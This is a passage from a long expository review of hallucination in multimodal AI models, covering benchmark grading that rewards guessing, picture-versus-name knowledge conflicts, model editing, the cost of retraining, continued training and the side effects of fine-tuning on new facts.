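A model can also make errors because it can't represent the problem well. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. Models process chunks such as "EEP" instead of single letters, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 got the right answer by spelling the word out. Kalai and colleagues also describe an old type of model that predicts each word from the previous two. It can't tell whether "was completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind", so it gets at least half of these cases wrong. The same reasoning applies to a vision encoder that produces identical vectors for two pictures that need different answers.

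### Grading that rewards a guess

Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but most tests discourage it. They give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points more on average than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

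"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that each question state a confidence threshold t, with one point for a correct answer and a deduction of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong one. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points. A model that is 80% confident therefore gains an average of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points by answering, while one that is 60% confident loses an average of 0.6.

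Tests with pictures have the same problem. On WorldVQA, the naming test described earlier, GPT-5.2 scored above GPT-5.1 mainly because it declined fewer questions. If the test deducted one point for each wrong answer, GPT-5.2 would score about −39 and GPT-5.1 about −35, reversing their order.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 short factual questions. They compared ordinary answers with a safeguard in which the model answers twice and declines if the answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the question stated the grading rule, the safeguard raised all four models' scores at every penalty, although with no penalty the model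 chose the better of its two answers instead of declining. When the penalty for a wrong answer was three or nine points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than if they had declined every question.

### Objections to this account

The lower limits apply to base models, but people mostly use models that have had further training. Kalai and colleagues reject the idea that hallucination is inevitable, pointing out that a program with a database of answers and a calculator could answer the questions those cover and decline the rest. Their formula therefore explains where the tendency comes from, but can't predict how often a released chatbot makes things up.

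Another objection concerns how the theory defines truth. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version, by Kalai and Vempala, counts as a fact anything that the source of the training documents could contain. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate only if it produced statements absent from Wikipedia. The 2025 version separates valid statements from errors directly, but still assumes that the training data contains only valid ones. Outdated statements such as "Messi plays for Barcelona" violate that assumption, and repeating them in the training data makes errors more likely. Kalai and colleagues expect flawed data to raise error rates further, but their formula does not estimate by how much.

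The claim about grading is also only partly tested. In the 2026 experiment, a different grading rule changed which method scored best. It is still unknown whether new leaderboard rules would lead companies to train models differently.

### A further step that can fail

The theory allows for images as part of the input, but it treats the picture and question as a single prompt. In practice, a model that can handle each step separately may still fail when it has to combine them. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Evaluating Multimodal Knowledge Reasoning Consistency of Multimodal Large Language Models*, measured how often this happens. They adopted the division between recognizing an entity and recalling a fact about it that Zhang and colleagues had used, and asked three questions for each item:

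1. Who or what is in the picture?
2. What is the fact, when the question gives the name and the picture is plain black?
3. What is the fact, when the question refers only to the picture?

Their *consistency rate* is how often a model that answers the first two questions correctly also answers the third correctly. With one fact to recall, GPT-4o scored 86.4%, LLaVA-NeXT 74.6%, Qwen2-VL 74.4% and mPLUG-Owl3, another open model from 2024, 72.5%.

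Some questions required a chain of facts, such as the country of the author of a pictured book. With four facts in the chain, GPT-4o fell to 79.1%, Qwen2-VL to 49.2% and mPLUG-Owl3 to 21.2%. The models had answered the same chains correctly when the questions were posed in words, so the difficulty of the chain alone does not explain these failures. Some of the samples were probably small, since the published percentages for mPLUG-Owl3 on chains of two facts fit only 21 questions.

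Models were more consistent when the picture hinted at the answer. A football shirt suggests a person's sport, but nothing in a portrait reveals a spouse's name. Telling the models to identify and describe the picture before answering also helped, raising GPT-4o to 90.7% and Qwen2-VL to 82.6% on questions about a single fact. This fits the earlier finding that writing the name down makes facts easier to retrieve.

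### The same fact by picture and by name

A test of average accuracy can miss these inconsistencies. In *Unraveling Cross-Modality Knowledge Conflicts in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked about 6,000 multiple-choice questions twice, once with a picture and once with the sentence "This is an image of" followed by the name of the picture's subject. They call the share of questions whose answer changed the *flip rate*.

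On one of their two sets of questions, Qwen2-VL-7B was almost equally accurate either way, with 63.2% from names and 61.7% from pictures. Yet even for things it recognized, it gave different answers 22.5% of the time. The gap in average accuracy on those recognized things was only 2.2 points. Zhu and colleagues subtracted this gap from the flip rate and attributed the remaining 20.4% to conflicting knowledge:

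conflict rate ≥ flip rate − (accuracy from names − accuracy from pictures)

On the other set, the flip rate fell from 41.7% for the 7B version of LLaVA to 24.9% for the 34B version, while the estimated conflict rate hardly changed, from 21.4% to 20.5%. The researchers concluded that larger models connect pictures to facts better but still hold conflicting knowledge.

The figure may not be a true lower limit on conflicting knowledge. A model that hasn't learned a fact may guess one wrong answer from the picture and another from the name, and the formula counts this as a conflict.

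Text-only models also change their answers when a user rewords a question. Replacing a name with a picture is a more drastic change, because the model has to supply the name itself.

### Two standards of truth

Kalai and colleagues distinguish *intrinsic* hallucinations, which contradict the prompt, from *extrinsic* ones, which contradict the training data or the outside world. Text-only models produce both kinds. For example, a summary that misstates its source document is an intrinsic hallucination, and an invented birthday is an extrinsic one. For a multimodal model, the prompt includes the picture, so the invented crest on Messi's shirt is intrinsic. The claim about Boca Juniors is extrinsic because it contradicts facts about the world.

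The two standards can also require different answers. *Large Vision-Language Model Alignment and Misalignment* (2025), a survey, gives the example of a picture in which a tomato isn't red. A model may call it red anyway, or explain its colour by guessing how ripe it is. The model should answer "What colour is this tomato?" from the picture and "What colour are ripe tomatoes?" from knowledge of the world, so a correct answer to one is not evidence that it can answer the other.

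In the tests with altered animals and logos, learned expectations overrode the picture, but *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) found the reverse. Given only the words "The wolf is howling at the", LLaVA-NeXT gave "moon" a probability of 78% and Gemma 3 gave it 100%. When a picture suggesting "sun" was added, those probabilities fell to 17% and 0.02%. Across the whole test, the two models favored the answer that fits general knowledge in only 27% and 24% of cases.

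The study calls this a fall in factual accuracy, but "sun" is the right word if the sentence describes the picture. The two studies may have found opposite results partly because they changed the images in different ways. A sun in place of the moon is a separate object and easy to notice, while a fifth leg is a small change to a familiar animal. Neither study supports a general rule about whether models follow the image or what they learned in training.

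The words in a prompt can also contradict the picture. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested prompts that gave the wrong number of objects in a picture. Models corrected the number less often when the picture contained more objects. As with the outdated texts described earlier, models relied more on the text they were given when they had less evidence against it. Text-only models face similar conflicts between a document and what they have learned, but not between a statement and a picture.

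### Corrections made in words

After an editor corrects a fact in a text-only model, the model should give the new answer however a user words the question. A multimodal model should also give it when a picture replaces the name. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Knowledge be Transferred from Unimodal to Multimodal?* with a benchmark of 3,676 examples. In one example, they used only text to replace John Fowles with William Gibson as author of *The French Lieutenant's Woman*, then showed the model a picture of the book and asked who wrote it.

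The table gives their results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The last column is for side effects, tested with the same kind of question about a different picture, such as one of *To Kill a Mockingbird*. The model should keep its old answer on these questions, and a higher score is better.

| Method | Same question in text | Reworded in text | With a picture | Other pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.3 | 30.7 |
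| IKE (puts the new fact in the prompt) | 100.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 20.2 |
| MEND (a second network calculates the weight changes) | 98.6 | 98.4 | 67.9 | 46.1 |
| ROME (rewrites a fact inside the network) | 97.8 | 95.6 | 30.6 | 57.9 |
| SERAC (stores edits outside the model) | 90.0 | 84.5 | 26.1 | 14.4 |

Every method worked well with rewording, but three of the five did much worse with a picture. The two that succeeded had serious side effects. After fine-tuning, the model often gave the edited answer for other subjects, so it might name William Gibson as the author of *To Kill a Mockingbird*. This happened about as often with text questions, so this problem is not specific to pictures. IKE scored only 1.0 for keeping the model's original answers to unrelated picture questions.

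To explain the failures, Fang and colleagues identified the units inside the network that contributed most to each answer. They calculated what share of the units behind the picture answer also took part in the answer from the name:

M1 = |N_SO ∩ N_IO| / |N_IO|

N_SO is the set of units used to answer from the name, and N_IO is the set used to answer from the picture. ROME edits carried over to questions asked with the picture 75.7% of the time where M1 was at least 0.15, but only 1.5% of the time where it was 0.05 or less. An edit made in words seems to carry over when both questions use the same part of the network. This agrees with the explanation that LLaVA models identify a picture too late to use the layers that normally supply facts about a name.

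Fine-tuning succeeded in both groups. The researchers found that fine-tuning made less use of the units involved in recognizing the picture, and concluded that it had tied the answer to the wording of the question. *Uncovering and Mitigating Transient Blindness in Multimodal Model Editing* (2025) similarly warns that an edit aimed only at text can make a model ignore the picture, even when its answer looks right.

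Fang and colleagues tested only models from 2023. A newer model that writes the book's title before answering turns the picture question into a text question, which should make the edit more likely to work. But models that generate images still lose most edits. In *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* (2026), edited facts appeared in the generated pictures only about one-eighth to one-quarter as often as in text.

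### The two kinds of model compared

The percentages in the last row are the LLaVA-1.5 results, with text questions standing in for a text-only model.

| | Text-only model | Multimodal model |
|---|---|---|
| Source of error | Missing, rare or outdated facts; guessing; misleading text | The same, plus missed visual detail, wrong names and conflicts between picture and words |
| Means of checking | Compare the answer with the prompt and a reliable, current source | Inspect the picture, confirm what it shows, then check the facts in a source |
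| Does a correction made in words carry over? | To reworded questions, 85 to 100% of the time | To pictures, 26 to 100% of the time, depending on the method |

Having to check the image as well as the facts makes automatic correction harder. A program can compare an answer about Messi's club with a database only after the man in the photograph has been identified as Messi. If another model identifies him, it may make the same mistake as the first.

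### Is the difference lasting?

Some results suggest the difference will fade. Venhoff and colleagues found that some models recall facts as well from pictures as from names, probably because they were trained enough on images and text together. Native models get such training from the start, and adapter models can catch up. On this view, poor recall from pictures is a weakness of particular models, and corrections made in words should carry over better to pictures as models improve.

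The opposing view emphasizes recognition errors. Those tests excluded pictures that the models misnamed, and misidentification still accounted for most of the wrong answers that Min and colleagues found in newer models. Giving the model the name would correct many of these answers, but a person who photographs an unfamiliar building often doesn't know its name.

Recognition will probably remain a separate source of error even if models become as good at recalling facts from pictures as from names. Nothing about a face reveals the person's name, so a model has to learn the link between them. It then has to recognize the person in new pictures, with different light, clothes and age. More photographs would help with well-known people, but some people's pictures will always be rare or missing from the training data.

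## What does it cost to retrain a model, and when is that too much?

Researchers who work on correcting models after training usually assume that retraining on newer data costs too much, but they seldom say how much it costs. Developers publish enough about their training to allow a rough estimate, which depends on the size of the model, how much of its training the developer repeats and how many facts the new run corrects.

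### The claim in papers on editing

Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Can We Edit Multimodal Large Language Models?*, extended the argument to models that take images. They wanted to keep a model's knowledge current "without incurring significant retraining costs", a concern they traced to 2020 work on text models. They added that retraining might be unaffordable and hard to carry out, but did not estimate the cost.

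The premise has changed little since. *Generalizable Multimodal Large Language Model Editing via Invariant Trajectory Learning* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls for corrections "in a cost-efficient manner". *ROSE* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) considers a different alternative to editing, fine-tuning all of a model's weights, and calls it "computationally prohibitive". Neither paper supports its statement with a figure. *ROSE* reports computing requirements only for its own editing method, which takes a second or two per fact on one gaming graphics card.

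### Counting the operations

A common rule of thumb estimates the computation needed for training as

C ≈ 6 · N · D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. To process one token, the model multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a sum, which is two operations per parameter. Training then works backwards through the network to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations per parameter.

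Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, makes a convenient example. *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) puts its training on images and text at 4.1 trillion tokens. Rounding to 4 trillion gives

6 × (72 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations

If a graphics processor (GPU) does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the job takes 1.2 million GPU-hours. At a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, it costs $2.4 million.

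The assumed speed is optimistic. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, made similar estimates for the research group Epoch AI with this formula:

cost = operations / (peak speed × utilization × 3600) × price per GPU-hour

Utilization is the share of a GPU's peak speed that training achieves. The H800 GPU peaks at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so the figure of 4 × 10¹⁴ implies a utilization of about 40%. They assumed a utilization of 15 to 35% and prices of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. With those ranges, the same training costs between $2.1 million and $9.7 million.

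The rule of thumb also includes some computation that the developers skipped, because they updated only the vision encoder during the first 1.5 trillion tokens. Even if every step used the text model, not updating its weights would have saved about a third of the operations for those tokens, or about 12% overall.

Smaller models cost much less to train. Song and colleagues report their main results on a model with 7 billion parameters. Training a model of that size on 4 trillion tokens would cost about $233,000 at the original speed and price. On the 1.4 trillion tokens that *Qwen2-VL* (2024) reports for an earlier Alibaba model, it would cost about $82,000.

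Fine-tuning takes even less computation. Training all 7 billion parameters on a million tokens of new examples takes 4.2 × 10¹⁶ operations, or less than two minutes on one GPU. The obstacle is memory, because standard training methods need about 16 bytes per parameter, or 112 gigabytes in total, and the GPU that Song and colleagues used has 24. Full fine-tuning doesn't fit on that GPU, but it costs little on rented servers. Song and colleagues' other objection, that fine-tuning makes a model forget what it knew, is more serious.

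### The text model underneath

The $2.4 million excludes the cost of training the language backbone. Qwen2.5-VL started from Qwen2.5, a text model already trained on 18 trillion tokens, according to *A Comparative Study of Specialized LLMs as Dense Retrievers* (2025). Repeating that training would add $10.8 million, for a total of $13.2 million. With Denain and Wu's ranges, the total is between about $11 million and $53 million.

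The table compares this model with Alibaba's later Qwen3-VL-235B, at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and $2 an hour.

| Training | Tokens | Operations | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, images and text | 4 trillion | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | $2.4 million |
| Its text backbone | 18 trillion | 7.8 × 10²⁴ | $10.8 million |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, images and text | 2.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | $0.4 million |
| Its text backbone | 35 trillion | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | $6.4 million |

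The later model is larger but cheaper to train by this estimate, because it uses only 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters for each token, a design called a *mixture of experts* (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). The token count for its backbone comes from *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). The real saving is probably smaller, because such models tend to use GPUs less efficiently and the last stage of training used very long inputs, for which the rule of thumb gives too low an estimate.

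Developers still train on a similar scale. *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) puts the main multimodal stage at about 4 trillion tokens, although nearly half of them are audio.

A developer can sometimes update a multimodal model's facts without first retraining its text model. After the first stage, Qwen2.5-VL's training updated all the weights and included plain text, so repeating those later stages with newer data could teach the model Messi's current club. But the 2.6 trillion tokens in those stages would have to outweigh whatever the text model had learned from 18 trillion older ones.

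### The largest models

The most capable models cost far more to train. Epoch AI used two methods to estimate the cost of training Grok 4, xAI's 2025 model, and both gave a median of $490 million. One method spreads the purchase price of the GPUs over their useful life and adds the cost of electricity.

In 2024, Epoch AI found that the cost of the leading training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and predicted runs costing more than $1 billion by 2027. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg charts Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026 and finds a roughly tenfold rise in cost since GPT-4 in 2023. The chart covers only models with a published estimate, so the actual record cost may be higher.

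Estimates based on rental prices, such as the $13.2 million above, can overstate what a large developer pays. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), costs based on rental prices are about twice as high as those for hardware the developer owns.

The final training run is only part of the cost of a new model. Denain and Wu found that these runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development in 2024. For two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 22.6% and 12.3%. Most of the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models the companies never released. A developer who only wants newer facts could reuse a known training recipe and avoid much of that expense.

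By these figures, MiniMax spent about $32 million and Z.ai about $27 million on final training runs in roughly a year, each for several models. These totals are consistent with the estimate of $13.2 million for one 72-billion-parameter model.

These costs are also small compared with what the largest developers spend in total. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A training run that cost as much as Grok 4's would equal less than five days of that spending.

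### What the computing bill leaves out

Newer data takes work to collect and clean. For Qwen3-VL, Alibaba had a fine-tuned model rewrite the captions of web images, searched for kinds of images the collection lacked, and filtered documents by subject. A developer reusing old data may also have to delete some of it when permission to keep it expires.

A newly trained model then has to go through the later training stages again. Qwen2.5-VL was fine-tuned on about 2 million examples, half of them text only, and then underwent preference training. Qwen3-VL had three later stages: fine-tuning on long written reasoning, imitation of stronger models, and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is expensive for the amount of computation it involves, because the model has to generate its own attempts. Denain and Wu assumed that it achieves a hardware utilization of at most 20%.

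Salaries are also a large part of the cost. Epoch AI estimated that research staff accounted for 29 to 49% of development costs for leading models such as GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, while energy accounted for only 2 to 6%.

Retraining can change any answer, including ones that were right, so the developer has to repeat the safety tests and check for *regressions*, tasks on which the new model does worse than the old one. Customers have to do the same for products they built on the model. None of the cost estimates above includes this work.

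On 2,000 GPUs, training the 72-billion-parameter model on images and text would take 25 days, and training its text backbone would take another 16 weeks. Qwen2-VL's training data ended in June 2023, 15 months before the model was released in September 2024.

Users of an open model may be unable to retrain it from scratch even if they have the money, because they lack some of the original training data. Anyone can download the weights of Qwen3-VL, but its training data included 30 million in-house images for teaching it to read text and 4 million internal documents. A user could pay to train the released model further, but could not repeat the original training with the outdated facts replaced.

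### How image encoders age

Retraining is worth its price only if the old model has become noticeably worse. Garg, Farajtabar and colleagues (2023) measured this for vision encoders in *TiC-CLIP*. They dated 12.7 billion image-caption pairs by when each first appeared in a public web archive, from 2014 to 2022, and tested how well encoders matched images with captions from each period.

OpenAI's CLIP, whose training data ended in 2020, scored about 8% lower on material from 2021 and 2022 than encoders trained on newer data. The gap was largest for captions that mentioned COVID-19. The encoders differed in other ways too, but CLIP did relatively well on material from 2014 to 2016, so the age of its training data probably explains much of the gap.

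CLIP trailed the newer encoders by only about 1% on average at naming ordinary kinds of objects in pictures, and by about 4% on motor vehicles. Standard tests with fixed images did not show the problem at all, and on some of them CLIP looked slightly more robust than they did. The age of the encoder is therefore a poor reason to retrain a model that describes dogs and chairs, but a better one if the model has to recognize new cars or events.

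### Continuing instead of starting over

A developer can also resume training from the latest version of a model instead of starting from random weights. Garg and colleagues compared the two approaches on CLIP-style encoders, with new data arriving once a year.

Suppose that T batches of data arrive and training on one batch costs C. A developer who starts over each time, and trains on everything so far, pays C for the first model, 2C for the second and so on:

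C + 2C + … + TC = T(T + 1)/2 · C

A developer who resumes training and uses C for each of T batches uses only TC in total, which is less than starting over each time by a factor of (T + 1)/2. Starting over takes four times as much with seven yearly batches, and 2.5 times as much with the four batches in their smaller collections. The saving depends on how often the developer updates the model, and there is none with a single batch.

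Cheaper training is useful only if the resulting encoders are as good. The table gives the researchers' results for one of their larger collections. The last two columns show how well the encoders matched images and captions from the latest year in their training data and from earlier years.

| Method | Operations | ImageNet | Same year | Earlier years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start over each year | 1.1 × 10²⁰ | 53.6% | 58.6% | 64.3% |
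| Resume, with all old data mixed in | 2.7 × 10¹⁹ | 48.9% | 57.3% | 62.1% |
| The same, with more computation | 4.1 × 10¹⁹ | 53.0% | 57.8% | 63.0% |
| Resume, with new data only | 2.7 × 10¹⁹ | 44.7% | 58.4% | 52.6% |

Resuming training with the old data mixed in, a method called *replay*, worked nearly as well as retraining from scratch and used 2.7 times less computation. Without replay, the encoder learned the new year's data just as well but lost much of what it had learned from earlier years.

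Text models show similar savings. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 3 billion parameters on 114 monthly snapshots of the web, from May 2013 to July 2024. They used 110 billion tokens for the first month and divided another 330 billion among the rest. For comparison, they trained seven models from scratch, one for about every two years of data. These took 1.16 trillion tokens in total, 2.6 times the 440 billion used for the monthly approach.

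The best version used old data for half of each month's training tokens and made smaller changes to the weights as time went on. It matched the models trained from scratch at predicting unseen web text from earlier months and did better on text from the current month, partly because it was never two years out of date.

The factor of 2.6 again depends on repeated updates. Training the last of the seven models took 220 billion tokens, half as many as the whole continued run. But a developer who already has a model needs only the next monthly update, which took about 2.9 billion tokens, compared with 220 billion for starting over.

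Li and colleagues found no method of continued training that beat retraining from scratch on every test. The models trained from scratch did better than every continued one on the documentation of NumPy, an established programming library. They also averaged 50.6% on 22 general tests, against 49.3% for the continued model that did best on web text.

Neither study shows that continued training corrects answers about pictures. CLIP does not answer questions, and the models in TiC-LM take only text. Li and colleagues measured how well their models predicted text, because accuracy tests were too noisy to use on models of that size.

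### Why newer data can leave an old answer in place

Training on newer data does not delete the older data. In the earlier invented example, 900 of 1,200 statements about Messi's current club named Barcelona and only 60 named Inter Miami. Suppose another year of web pages adds 300 statements, 240 naming Inter Miami and 60 from old pages that still name Barcelona. Inter Miami's share rises from 5% to 20%, but Barcelona still has 64%. A model retrained from scratch on all 1,500 statements could learn about the move and still answer an undated question with Barcelona.

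The date of a web snapshot doesn't reliably show how old its contents are. Li and colleagues found that models often did best on a given month's Wikipedia facts only after training on snapshots from years later. They suggest that the web archive may collect Wikipedia's pages late.

Removing duplicates from training data can also remove updated facts. If a page changes one fact and keeps the rest, a program that compares it with earlier versions may discard the new version as a copy. Li and colleagues removed duplicates only within each month for this reason. For Qwen3-VL, Alibaba removed image captions that were too similar in meaning, and two captions that differ only in the name of a player's club might well count as similar.

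Older models also help prepare data for newer ones. Garg and colleagues found that choosing training pairs with an existing CLIP model favoured older material. Encoders trained on that selection did 6% better on fixed tests but over 5% worse at matching images and captions across the years. A version of Qwen2.5-VL rewrote captions for Qwen3-VL. It had the original text to work from, but it could also have added outdated facts.

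Replaying old training data helps a model retain knowledge that is still correct, but it also repeats outdated information. In tests by Li and colleagues, replay improved predictions of mathematical discussions and NumPy's documentation. It made predictions worse for PyTorch, a newer library that changes faster, because much of the replayed text dated from before PyTorch existed.

Rare subjects may gain the least from retraining. Alibaba included well-known entities more often in Qwen3-VL's training data and obscure ones less often, so that each well-known one appeared often enough to be learned. That choice makes sense for a general model, but it means a new photograph of an obscure politician adds little to what the model learns.

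The newest Claude models did much better than earlier ones on undated questions about Vietnam's provincial reform, but they still named the new province alone only about half the time.

### New releases and their cutoffs

Some companies can afford to retrain their models often. Alibaba, for example, released Qwen2-VL in September 2024, Qwen2.5-VL in early 2025, Qwen3-VL later that year and Qwen3.5-Omni in spring 2026, each with its own large round of multimodal training.

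Stated knowledge cutoffs advance over periods of a year or more. OpenAI's moved forward by nearly two years between GPT-4.1 and GPT-6 Astra. But a cutoff may stay the same from one release to the next, as it did between Claude Fable 5.1 and its successor, Fable 5.2. In some domains, Gemini 3.8 Flash's knowledge may be no newer than that of the much older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A new name does not necessarily mean a larger training run either. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 took less computation to train than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI put more of its effort into the later stages of training. The release date is also a poor guide to a model's knowledge cutoff, so a user who needs newer facts should check the cutoff itself.

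### The cost per fact

Retraining a model costs nearly the same whether the developer wants to correct one fact or a million, so the cost per fact is much higher when there are only a few to correct.

| What the developer pays for | One fact | Each of a million facts |
|---|---|---|
| Image and text training of a 72-billion-parameter model | $2.4 million | $2.40 |
| The same, plus its text backbone | $13.2 million | $13.20 |
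| A run at the price of Grok 4 | $490 million | $490 |
| Extra text in a run that is going ahead anyway | 3 cents | 3 cents |

The last row is based on an assumed 100 documents of 500 tokens each, all stating the new fact. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and $2 an hour, training this model on a million tokens costs about 60 cents, so 50,000 tokens cost 3 cents. Adding a thousand captioned photographs of a newly elected official, at a thousand tokens each, would cost another 60 cents. Finding and checking the documents and photographs would cost far more than training on them.

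The figures for a million facts also hold only if the run replaces every old answer. If it replaces only half of them, each successful correction costs twice as much.

The editing papers are clearly right that retraining costs too much to correct a single fact. Retraining a model to update Messi's club would cost $2.4 million, while an edit takes a few seconds of computing. For a million facts, the comparison is much closer than those papers suggest. Retraining then costs $2.40 per fact, little more than paying a person to check one, and the same run also brings in new entities and new pictures.

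### Who can afford to retrain, and for which errors

Large developers can afford to retrain and already do so regularly. Including a new fact in the next run costs them almost nothing extra, but the correction arrives months late. That delay is acceptable for a football transfer in an archive search, but not for a news photograph. When Grok wrongly located the picture of Mariam Dawwas in Yemen, the false answer spread within days, and no training run could have corrected it in time.

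A university group or a small company could perhaps pay $82,000 to retrain a 7-billion-parameter model, if it had the data. Retraining a 72-billion-parameter model would cost more than most research budgets allow. A business that uses a closed model only through the developer's servers can't retrain it at any price.

Whether to retrain a model depends as much on the kind of error as on the budget. Outdated facts are the weakest reason for a dedicated training run, because there are many of them, they keep changing, and the model may still repeat them after training on new data. The case is stronger when a model can't name a person or species, because it has to learn from pictures what they look like. Large-scale training may also be needed when a model is poor at recalling facts about what a picture shows. Qwen2.5-VL, which had 4 trillion tokens of multimodal training, was among the models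 that Venhoff and colleagues found to be largely free of this problem.

Retraining on newer data alone would not help a model that counts four legs on a five-legged puma, because almost every puma in the newer photographs would also have four legs.

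## Can new facts be added by further training or supplied with the question?

Fine-tuning and retrieval both require far less computation than retraining. In two large tests on multimodal models, supplying the right text corrected many more answers than fine-tuning did, without changing the weights. In practice, a system first has to find that text, which for a photograph usually depends on recognizing what the picture shows.

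### How fine-tuning changes the weights

Suppose a training example consists of a photograph of Messi, the question "Which club does this person play for?" and the answer "Inter Miami". Fine-tuning then works as follows:

1. The model processes the photograph and the question and gives each token of the correct answer a probability.
2. The training program calculates the loss, −Σₜ log p(aₜ | x, q, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁), where x is the image, q is the question and aₜ is token t of the answer. The loss is high if the model gave the correct answer a low probability.
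3. The program works backwards through the network to find how each weight affected the loss, then changes the weights slightly to reduce it.
4. It repeats this with the other examples, usually going through the whole set several times. Each pass is an *epoch*.

*Full fine-tuning* changes all the weights. *Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and trains two much smaller matrices, B and A, whose product it adds to W:

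W′ = W + (α/r) · BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. With a *rank* r of 64, B is 4,096 × 64 and A is 64 × 4,096, so LoRA trains only 524,288 numbers, about 3% as many. The constant α scales the addition. LoRA needs far less memory than full fine-tuning, but both methods change how the model processes every input, not just questions about Messi.

### New facts can damage old ones

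Concern about this side effect dates back to work on text models. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on short factual questions. They counted a fact as unknown if the original model answered the question wrong in all 170 attempts. They varied the share of unknown facts in the training set and tested the model on other questions.

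The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than familiar ones. When the researchers stopped training after 5 to 10 epochs, at the point where accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, the unknown facts had done almost no harm, but the model had learned few of them. With longer training it learned them all and got worse at other questions. A simple formula fitted the results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · K − 8.3 · U

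K and U are the shares of the training set made up of known and unknown examples that the model has learned. If half the set is unknown, a model that has learned only the known half should score 40.6%. Learning the unknown half as well lowers the score to 36.4%.

The damage was greatest when every training example was unknown to the model. After 50 epochs, the model correctly answered only 55.8% of the questions that the original model had reliably answered correctly. Stopping early kept that figure at 95.6%, but it is little help for teaching the model new facts.

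*Stick to What You Know* (2026) lists later controlled studies that found the same effect in long answers and in ordinary instruction data. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the effect in newer text models with up to 8 billion parameters. Accuracy on familiar facts outside the training set peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned 8,000 new facts. Accuracy stayed stable when they trained only on familiar facts.

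The forgetting seems to come from interference between similar things, not from a lack of capacity. After training on examples that placed a made-up city called Bergadena in Greece, a model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When random codes replaced the city-like names, the model forgot almost nothing, even after a million new facts. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that newly learned answers become more likely even in unrelated contexts. Updating a model on one footballer's club would therefore probably cause more errors about other footballers than about unrelated subjects such as glaciers.

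Kaplan and colleagues greatly reduced the damage with *self-distillation*. They trained the model briefly on familiar facts, saved a copy, and then added a penalty whenever further training moved its probabilities away from the copy's:

loss = loss on the new examples + λ · distance from the copy's probabilities

The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty. The model learned nearly as many new facts as before, and its accuracy on familiar ones fell by only about 2 points. LoRA did not stop the model from forgetting familiar facts. Accuracy on them was 78 to 84% with LoRA, 78% with ordinary fine-tuning and 91% with self-distillation.

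### MMKU-Bench

*MMKU-Bench*, from March 2026, tested fine-tuning on questions about pictures. It has more than 49,000 images and 25,792 items, of which 52% are changed facts and 48% are unknown facts. The researchers updated two models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL2.5-8B.

For the changed facts, they chose questions that both models had answered correctly, mostly about plants, birds and buildings, and had GPT-4o invent a different answer to each. For the unknown facts, they compared copies of Wikipedia from February and November 2025 and collected entities, such as people, films and sports events, that appeared only in the later copy. The test questions used different pictures and wording from the training examples.

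The table gives the share of answers that contained the new fact word for word. For the last row, the researchers left the model's weights unchanged and gave it a text with all the necessary information.

| Method | Qwen, changed | Qwen, unknown | InternVL, changed | InternVL, unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | – | 5.2% | – | 5.0% |
| LoRA | 31.5% | 11.2% | 29.5% | 12.7% |
| Full fine-tuning | 38.4% | 18.2% | 35.2% | 17.4% |
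| Preference training, best of three methods | 36.7% | 18.5% | 35.2% | 17.7% |
| Right text supplied | 69.4% | 79.4% | 67.0% | 76.0% |

Fine-tuning removed old answers more reliably than it taught new ones. After full fine-tuning, Qwen gave the old answer 6.1% of the time, and at least 55% of its answers contained neither the old fact nor the new one. One edit changed an animal's habitat from Canada to Germany, but several methods produced a model that answered "South America".

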